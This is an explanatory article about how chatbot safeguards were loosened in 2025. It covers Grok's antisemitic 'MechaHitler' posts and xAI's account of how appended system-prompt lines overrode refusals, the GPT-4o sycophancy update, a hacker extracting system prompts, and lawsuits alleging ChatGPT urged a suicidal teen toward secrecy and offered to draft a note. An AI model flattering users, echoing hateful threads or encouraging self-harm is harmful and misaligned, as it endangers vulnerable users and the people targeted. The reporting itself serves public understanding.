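# Chatbot harms after looser safeguards in 2025, and the partial tightening that followed

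## What are chatbot safeguards, and what had been loosened by early 2025?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, from Elon Musk's company, run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. With only this training, a model will continue almost any text, including text that no company wants to be responsible for. Companies therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that limit what a chatbot says or who may use it.

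In 2025 several companies relaxed some of these limits, so their chatbots refused less often. That year Grok published antisemitic posts on the social network X, and families sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters, over the suicides of teenagers. Whether the relaxed limits contributed to these harms depends on which limit changed, at which company, and when.

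### The layers that set a chatbot's behaviour

The deepest layer of safeguards is training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from raw text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score draws on human ratings and combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and liked by users. The finished model's caution depends on the relative weights of these signals and can't be set directly in code.

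Changing this layer takes a new round of training and testing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year. Restoring an older version is faster, and took around 24 hours in April 2025. Outsiders can't see the scores or their weights, and may not be told that the model has changed. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

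Companies write behaviour rules so that the people who score a chatbot's answers know what a good one looks like. OpenAI published its rules in May 2024 as the Model Spec, which *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented as guidance for the company's researchers and human trainers. It separates hard rules from defaults. Neither a user nor a business that builds on the model can override a hard rule, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb. A default applies unless one of them asks for something else. For example, ChatGPT is polite by default but will write a comic insult if a user asks for one.

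OpenAI can revise the Model Spec whenever its staff agree on new wording, but the model's behavior changes only after further training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the gap is usually zero to three months. Anyone can read the Spec and compare its versions. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, lists six versions from May 2024 to December 2025. Anthropic publishes a similar document, which it calls a constitution. The institute found no detailed rules from Google DeepMind or xAI, and Meta had only promised to publish some.

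The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, is much quicker to change. An edit can tighten or loosen a chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without retraining. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI decided that its new model was misbehaving and edited the system prompt that night. It began replacing the model itself the next day. This speed is also a risk, because an edit can go live without review. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process, according to the technology news site Neowin. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) records an earlier unauthorised edit that briefly censored Grok's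 answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

After the May incident, xAI put Grok's prompts on a public website. Anthropic has published Claude's prompts since August 2024, but Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version of the core prompt, which applies to only some chats. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no prompts for their deployed models as of mid-2026. OpenAI does publish its rules, while xAI, the other company that matters most here, has no detailed rules to publish.

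Classifiers, a further layer of safeguards, are separate models that scan messages and label them as acceptable or not. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that ChatGPT's classifiers can block replies that go against the main model's safety training, and that they apply stronger protections to minors and people who have not logged in. The company conceded that classifiers had let some content through because they rated it as less severe than it was, and said it was adjusting their thresholds, which it can do without changing the main model. OpenAI used to retrain a classifier for each new policy, but an internal tool now takes the written policy as an input, which makes updates faster, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Outsiders can see a threshold change only as a rise or fall in blocked replies.

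The last type of safeguard is product settings, such as age limits, parental controls and alerts. These are the easiest for the public to see because users and parents operate them directly, but the systems behind them can take many months to build. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025) still described age prediction as under development. Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. By 2026 OpenAI was using it to switch eligible accounts to a teenage version of ChatGPT automatically, even where the user had entered an adult's date of birth. OpenAI had at first written one ideal behaviour for all users, and later added protections for minors that applied when it knew the user's age. A default loosened with adults in mind could therefore reach a teenager whose age the company did not know.

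### The refusal threshold and its two errors

A chatbot's refusal threshold is the level of apparent risk at which it declines a request, redirects or adds caution instead of just answering. Loosening safeguards raises this threshold, so the chatbot steps in less often, and tightening them lowers it.

Wherever the threshold is set, the chatbot will make two kinds of error, which OpenAI illustrated with shoplifting. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the chatbot should have declined or redirected, such as one for tips on getting away with shoplifting. A false refusal is declining a request it should have answered, such as a small shop owner's question about which methods to look out for. A good answer to the shop owner contains much of what a thief would want to know. OpenAI acknowledged this and treated misuse of such answers as a matter for its usage policies, under which it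 can act against a user's account.

False refusals include interrupting a harmless request as well as declining it outright. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company and receives a list of ethical questions to consider first. That answer violates the Spec because the business is legal and the user did not ask for a moral assessment. People usually mean this behaviour when they call a chatbot preachy.

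Unless the model gets better at telling thieves from shopkeepers, moving the threshold can only reduce false refusals by allowing more harmful answers, or the reverse. A shopkeeper who is refused knows it and can complain, but a user who gets a harmful answer may be satisfied with it. A company that relies on complaints and ratings will therefore hear more about false refusals than about harmful answers. This bias applies to the complaints discussed below as a reason for loosening safeguards.

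Both errors can be reduced together. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. They found this brittle when intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from a pupil with a school project or from somebody building explosives. The newer method trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, for instance by giving a general answer that leaves out the risky detail. This method arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. When safeguards were loosened earlier that year, the choice was still closer to yes or no.

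### What the companies loosened, and their reasons

By early 2025, users had been complaining for some time on OpenAI's developer forum that ChatGPT avoided celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violent passages in fiction, according to the magazine Success. Orange warning labels on sensitive conversations also annoyed people, often because they appeared for no good reason. OpenAI removed the labels in February 2025. That month it also released a major revision of the Model Spec, which committed the company to "intellectual freedom". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) stated the principle that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", as long as the model does not cause significant harm to the user or others. Detailed bomb instructions and violations of privacy remained off limits. The company also wanted the section on refusals to cover every reason it had for declining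 a request, so a refusal for any other reason now counts as a mistake.

OpenAI defended the change by arguing that AI tools increasingly shape public discussion and that progress needs a free exchange of views. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published that July, it said that "too much caution can limit exploration" and that it wanted ChatGPT to be open, "not preachy or closed off". Later it added that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of the social good, one company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Success saw a competitive motive as well. These reasons are compatible, and the concern about one company's power seems serious for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

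The revision did not loosen everything. In the 2024 Spec, the recommended reply to a user who insisted that the Earth is flat was that the chatbot was not there to persuade anyone. The 2025 version asked for critical feedback where appropriate, and ChatGPT still described the flat Earth as a conspiracy narrative when heise online's *Model Specs* reported on the change. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec much better than they had in May 2024, and attributed most of the gain to better training. It is harder to establish how far ChatGPT's behaviour changed, because that result measures agreement with the rules and doesn't show how many fewer requests ChatGPT refused.

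xAI had sold permissiveness from the beginning. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The company gave reasons too: it wanted tools that people of all backgrounds and political views would find useful, it wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it promised to work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Musk put the point more bluntly. The Week, in *How Grok, Elon Musk's 'rebellious' AI bot, differs from the others*, quotes him as equating "woke" training with teaching an AI to lie, a danger he called "deadly". The promise of a "non-woke" alternative to ChatGPT was central to Grok's appeal, as Lee (2025), in *Grok promised bias-free chat. Then came the edits*, observed. On this view excessive caution is a form of dishonesty, and loosening makes a chatbot more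 accurate. The argument works only if the person choosing the "politically incorrect" claims can tell the true ones from the false. When Musk asked X users in June 2025 for such claims to train Grok on, the suggestions included Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

### Loosened, never strict, or strict and not followed

Some of the chatbot scandals of 2025 resulted from loosened safeguards, but two other situations produce similar headlines.

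The clearest case of a company loosening a rule is OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, because anyone can compare the old text with the new. There is a separate dispute over whether OpenAI loosened its wording on self-harm in the same way before the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents sued the company.

Some chatbots, such as Grok, were never strict. xAI advertised Grok from the start as a chatbot that answers questions others reject, so its general permissiveness in 2025 was not new. It became looser still in July 2025, when xAI told it to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

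Sometimes the rule was strict but the model did not follow it. The standard example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users regardless of the truth or their welfare. OpenAI admitted that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, although the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI initially concluded that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which tends to favour agreeable answers. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy.

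OpenAI lists several reasons a model may not follow its written rules. Training may lag behind a revised rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Rewriting a rule helps if the rule itself is bad, but these failures require different training and better tests.

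A harmful reply looks much the same in each of these situations, so telling them apart requires dated records of the company's instructions to the model as well as a transcript. Such records exist for OpenAI's written rules but mostly not for its system prompts. After the April update, outsiders had to rely on a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompts. xAI's public record is also incomplete. In July 2025, the company blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a particular line in the system prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the prompt history xAI had published.

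## How did an instruction to be "politically incorrect" end in praise of Hitler?

xAI's explanation of the July 2025 posts depends partly on the line that Willison could not find. Outsiders can't inspect the code that the company blamed, but they can compare its account with the order of events and with the prompts it did publish.

### From the announcement to the apology

In June 2025 Grok replied to a user on X that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. That was true, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference, but his post did not describe the changes.

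On Sunday evening xAI added several lines to Grok's published system prompt, The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated". It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, without mentioning this to the user. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that the new prompt was more aggressive than earlier ones. The Verge noted that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

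These lines applied to the @grok account. Users tag it in a post, usually to check a claim or get a joke, and it posts a reply that anyone on X can read.

On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler. The best-known thread began with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which called children who had died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok wrongly connected the account with a woman in an old video, pointed to the Jewish surname and added a catchphrase that antisemites use about such names. A user then asked Grok to name the person from 20th-century history who could best handle "this problem", and it chose Hitler. When another user asked why, Grok described the measures of the Holocaust with approval, according to Czopek.

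Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, apparently when a user made it choose between two offensive names. Many of the posts have disappeared, so much of the record is screenshots. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, warned that users had picked the most shocking examples, and that a screenshot wouldn't show any invisible instructions in a message to Grok. He still thought the posts were extremely bad, and xAI has never disputed that Grok wrote them.

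xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that same Tuesday. By the afternoon Grok had stopped giving text answers and was replying only with images, and later it stopped doing that too. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". xAI also released a new model, Grok 4, which it had planned before the scandal. The apology came in the night of 11 to 12 July, when the company said it was sorry for the "horrific behavior that many experienced" and gave its explanation.

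### What xAI blamed

In a statement reproduced in full on the Dutch website *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed a code path "upstream" of the @grok account, in the software that prepares the model's input, and said the language model itself was not the cause. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to this software began adding retired instructions to the end of that input. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the account off at 3:13 pm the next day.

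The statement lists eleven appended instructions. Some look harmless, such as replying in the same language as the post. To find the culprits, xAI says it ran ablations, experiments that take out one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour goes away. It blamed these three:

- Grok was to "tell it like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok was to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and "reflect that in your response".
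- Grok was to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat information from the original post.

According to xAI, these lines caused Grok to set aside its "core values" in some cases to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction about tone made it follow the earlier posts when it should have refused.

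xAI's statement doesn't mention the published permission to make politically incorrect claims, which the company had added on purpose two days earlier. This somewhat weakens the link between the scandal and that change. xAI describes the return of the three retired instructions as an accident, but somebody at the company had chosen to write and use them in the first place.

The public record supports this account only in part. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) found that the "tell it like it is" sentence was missing from the public prompts. Another appended instruction, which calls Grok "extremely skeptical", uses the same words as the prompts xAI first released in May 2025, which The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. One innocent explanation for the missing sentence is that xAI retired it before May, when it had not yet published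 any prompts. A less innocent one is that the public prompts were never complete. xAI copied them to the repository by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process so that the published text would always match the text in use.

### How such lines can override a refusal

Training makes a model likely to refuse when the input resembles hateful requests it learned to decline. Training also teaches the model to follow the operator's system prompt. These two habits usually don't conflict, because operators rarely ask for hatred. xAI's old instructions didn't ask for it either, but they could still bring the two habits into conflict.

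Suppose a user tags Grok in a thread full of Nazi jokes. The model receives the system prompt and the thread together, as one long text to continue. If the system prompt includes an instruction to reflect the tone of the post, the thread becomes a sample of the style the operator wants. That instruction produces friendly talk in a friendly thread about baseball, but here the reply that best matches the tone is another Nazi joke.

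The instruction to be human and engaging also makes a refusal less likely, because refusals sound mechanical and would not entertain a thread of extremists. The model might still avoid an answer that would offend people, but the remaining instruction is not to be afraid of offending them. Each instruction could pass for ordinary advice on writing for social media, but together they remove most of what made a refusal likely.

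Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. When the next user tags Grok, the model's input includes that reply along with everyone else's posts, and it predicts what would follow. Zvi Mowshowitz described this loop, in which a model that has produced an ugly statement then predicts what the kind of writer who makes such statements would write next. In the Steinberg thread, which followed this pattern, Grok remarked on a surname, then named Hitler, then defended his methods.

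The condition "well substantiated" at the end of the published line was weak protection against this. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. If he is right, a phrase such as "politically incorrect" can shift a model towards a whole style of writing, and a condition added after it won't reliably shift the model back.

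A classifier that scanned replies before they were posted could still have stopped the posts. On the evening of 8 July, the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that xAI previously had no such filter or an ineffective one. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said that if a system prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was like attaching a plane's wings "with duct tape". He said he would have wanted at least a hate speech detector.

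The danger was not new. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had baited it into praising Hitler. Microsoft took it down and apologised.

### Which explanation fits the timing

Besides the old instructions, people have blamed the published prompt line, Grok's use of X posts as sources, and its training. The table uses Pacific time, three hours behind the Eastern time in most news reports.

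| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| Saturday 5 July | Date of the earliest strange replies that users later collected |
| Sunday 6 July, 4:01 pm | xAI adds the "politically incorrect" line to the public prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | The old instructions become active, according to xAI |
| Tuesday 8 July | Grok praises Hitler, and xAI deletes the public line |
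| Tuesday 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI switches the account off |

The published line had been in force for 31 hours when, by xAI's account, the old instructions came back. It preceded the praise of Hitler, so it could have contributed. But Messing did not think it was the main cause, and Zvi Mowshowitz was confident that the same line in the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing like this. Within about a week, xAI was again allowing politically incorrect claims, and no wave of pro-Nazi posts on the scale of 8 July followed. This is only weak evidence that the line was not enough on its own, because xAI had by then also changed the model and much of the prompt.

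The old instructions fit the worst posts best. Reporters saw Grok's text replies stop that afternoon, which confirms the end of the 16-hour window, but only xAI has said when it started. In its MechaHitler reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Grok described the name as "engineered for maximum based output", and one of the appended instructions describes Grok as a "maximally based" AI. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who objects.) The shared wording is weak evidence that the old instructions were active when Grok wrote the reply, since "based" is a common word on X.

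The old instructions can't explain everything, though. According to the Daily Dot, users found strange replies going back to 5 July, two days before the window opened. Mirroring the thread also explains the Steinberg post less well than the later posts. The troll's message was cruel about dead children, but Grok brought up the Jewish surname. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

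Grok's choice of sources may account for some of the earlier trouble. In one exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Grok called the election of more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A user remarked that the published prompts had not changed and suspected that the system that fetches sources was responsible. Another observer noticed that xAI had removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and web search results about two days before the worst posts. A chatbot that treats posts on X as reliable will eventually repeat what extremists write there. xAI may have come to see this as a problem, because in its 6 July prompt it warned Grok only about bias in the media, while in the version after the apology it warned about "media and X users".

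Messing thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the published instruction. After Musk's June request for politically incorrect claims, some observers suspected that xAI had already fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on selected examples. Mowshowitz raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one area, such as writing insecure code, leads it to behave maliciously in others. He guessed that training had played some part.

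The main difficulty for this explanation is that the problem seems to have been limited to Grok's public account. Reports at the time suggested that the private Grok tab behaved normally, and xAI says that no other service using its models was affected. If a newly trained model had been the whole cause, private users should have seen the same behavior. Training must still have supplied the antisemitic catchphrases, because a model can't imitate phrases it has never seen. It is hard to establish how much of this training material came from X. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for disclosing which user data it trains on.

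xAI's own story shifted during the week as well. On 8 July it talked about finding places where "training could be improved", on 9 July Musk blamed manipulative users, and on 12 July the company blamed a code path and cleared the model. These statements could all be partly true. The likeliest reading is that the old instructions set off the posts of 8 July, in an account that xAI had already made more partisan and less careful about its sources. Nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed.

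### What tests of the prompts have found

A researcher could settle more of this by giving the same model the same extremist threads, with and without each instruction, and counting the antisemitic replies. No outside researcher seems to have published such a controlled experiment. xAI says it did something similar, but it released no numbers, sample threads or account of how often each instruction produced hate speech, so nobody else can check its conclusion.

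The New York Times ran the closest thing to an independent test. It put 41 political questions, from a survey by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's programming interface. It repeated the questions with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which recreated older versions of the chatbot. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports, for example, that Grok with its May prompt declined to say "without neutral statistics" whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

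By 11 July the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. About a third of its answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version of Grok, which did not have xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

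So a few lines of prompt can change Grok's political slant within days, though not always in the intended direction. The test does little to explain the praise of Hitler, because a survey question on taxes contains no hostile thread for the model to imitate. Political slant also differs from antisemitism, since a chatbot can move well to the right on economic policy without approaching Nazism.

### The warning in May

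The unauthorised edit of 14 May had already caused a similar failure, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in answer to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply didn't mention baseball. In the same month Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives".

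xAI said the edit required a specific answer on a political topic, but it never named the person responsible. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that, besides publishing its prompts, the company promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok constantly.

The new measures did little good in July. Publishing the prompts helped outsiders spot the "politically incorrect" line within about a day, but it could not reveal text that other software added afterwards. A review of prompt edits would also miss a change to the surrounding code, unless reviewers looked at the complete input that reached the model. Monitoring worked to some extent, since xAI says its staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the account stayed on until after 3 p.m.

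Testing before release had the same gap. According to xAI's statement, the company tests each model on its own, then with the @grok system prompt for the kinds of people who use X. Those tests only measure how Grok behaves with the prompt used at the time, so they wouldn't cover a later update that added eleven more instructions.

### Consequences and repairs

Grok had also insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Turkish authorities quickly opened a criminal investigation and a court ordered restrictions on access to Grok's content, according to eWeek. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and had defended Musk earlier that year, called the update "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic". Linda Yaccarino resigned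 as chief executive of X on 9 July and did not say whether the posts were a reason.

On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But a separate planned partnership between xAI and the US government collapsed after the episode, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

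xAI says it deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and simulated the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also says that it added monitoring and pre-release checks, but gives no details.

xAI also rewrote the public prompt, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the new version. xAI kept its deliberate choice to allow politically incorrect claims but now asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". It also let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a particular format on a political question, which seems a sensible response to users who make a chatbot pick between two bad options.

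On 15 July xAI disclosed two problems with its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, it searched the web, found viral jokes about the previous week's incident and answered "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said on the subject in order to agree with them. Willison (2025) noted that xAI responded by editing the prompt again, this time to require that answers come from Grok's "independent analysis". The surname problem is good evidence for the worry about sources, because Grok's earlier posts had become web content that a newer model, which had not written them, repeated as facts about itself.

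### Grok's record since then

In the broadest later comparison, ADL researchers ran more than 25,000 conversations with six chatbots between August and October 2025, after these repairs. The conversations covered hostility to Jews, hostility to Zionism and extremist ideas, and the researchers designed them to reflect ordinary use rather than attempts to break the system. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that every model had gaps. Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Claude came first with 80, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*.

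The index measures whether a chatbot recognises and rebuts hateful ideas, so a model loses points if it summarises an antisemitic document without objecting. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that it was still praising Hitler. On average, the six models did worst at summarising documents and best on survey questions. Grok's results were especially uneven. It detected bias at high rates in the survey questions but scored zero in some other parts of the test, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. The overall score also covers other kinds of extremism, and there is no result from before July 2025 to compare it with.

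When a user asks directly about Nazism, Grok now condemns it as strongly as its competitors do. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested several models in conversations where simulated users pressed for a clear judgement. Some of these users said that history judges the Nazis too harshly, and others took no position. On a scale where 10 was the strongest condemnation, Grok's answers to the sympathetic users were a 10 at every turn, as were those of the GPT, Claude and Gemma models. In this test, Grok showed no sign of agreeing with extremists as it had in July 2025.

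Grok's weak sourcing has lasted longer. In March 2026 the ADL put eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, in English and Persian. The ADL's *Lost in Translation* found that all four rejected antisemitic ideas less reliably in Persian. Grok also cited a Star Trek fan account on X and an account that appeared to impersonate the Ayatollah, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

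In November 2026 Musk replied to a white supremacist meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and asked Grok whether its claims were true. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Grok rated them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether the account behind the meme was Nazi. Grok answered yes, and quoted the account's praise of Hitler and the Nazis as evidence. A single exchange can't show how often this happens, but it fits the pattern in the ADL's scores, where Grok recognises Nazism when a user asks about it by name but is much less reliable when similar ideas are presented as a list of facts to check.

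## What do the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides allege, and what have courts decided?

Unlike Grok's worst answers, which were posted publicly, the conversations in the suicide cases were private, and most of what the public knows about them comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. A complaint is one side's account of what it intends to prove. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and in these cases they have not yet had to defend their choice in front of a jury.

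### The case against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court. She alleged that her son had become dependent on a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company had designed the app to hold children's attention without protecting them. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to launch and sustain the service while knowing its dangers.

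Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and breach of Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Character.AI is a service whose characters produce ideas and expression, which the First Amendment protects.

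Serious precedents support this argument. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a suit that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a young man's suicide. If a chatbot's replies are speech in the same sense as a song, then damages for a harmful reply penalize speech, and companies will keep their chatbots away from every dark subject. Users also have a right to receive ideas, including upsetting ones. The obvious objection is that a chatbot, unlike a song, composes each message for one person and adapts it to what that person has just confided.

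On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech yet, leaving open whether the argument could succeed later.

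She also had to decide whether the app was a product, because the strictest liability rules apply only to products. She ruled that it was a product for claims that arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check is clearly such a defect, but a character's message to a user is much harder to classify, because it is both an expression and a result of how the company built the app.

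Google and the founders stayed in the case too. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, thought the decision on the founders was especially notable because it could expose other founders to liability if they are closely involved in a harmful product.

No jury or appeals court tested these rulings. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms, with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. A settlement does not establish that a company did anything wrong. Conway's order does not bind other judges, though lawyers can cite its reasoning.

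Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Forty-two attorneys general, their states' chief legal officers, had objected to a sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes the people suing it wait for payment alongside its other creditors, so any family that has not settled may find little money left.

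### The Raine complaint

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Raines also sued Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and employees and investors they could not yet name.

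The fullest version of their case is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, filed two months later. It describes a boy who began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was telling it that he was anxious and that he found the thought of suicide calming. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see, while ChatGPT had seen it all.

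The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam from January 2025, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and, five days before his death, offered to draft a suicide note. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update it later withdrew, so that update can't explain his death. His parents blame the ordinary version of GPT-4o, citing its memory of personal details, humanlike warmth and tendency to prolong conversations.

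By their lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had stored his age, 16, and by March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

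The 1,275 mentions presumably include every reply in which ChatGPT named a suicide hotline, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide. Fewer than half of the flagged messages scored above 50%, but 23 messages in one 16-year-old's account scored above 90%, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The rise over four months is a clearer warning than any single score. The Raines also say that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. This supports their claim that the safeguard was badly designed, but somewhat undercuts their claim that OpenAI's systems tracked his crisis in real time.

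The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT already refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books, and that the company chose not to use a similar block for self-harm. The comparison is only partly fair, because refusing to reproduce a book does little harm, while ending a chat may cut off the only conversation a person in distress is having. The argument is much stronger for specific requests for information about methods, which a chatbot could refuse without ending the conversation.

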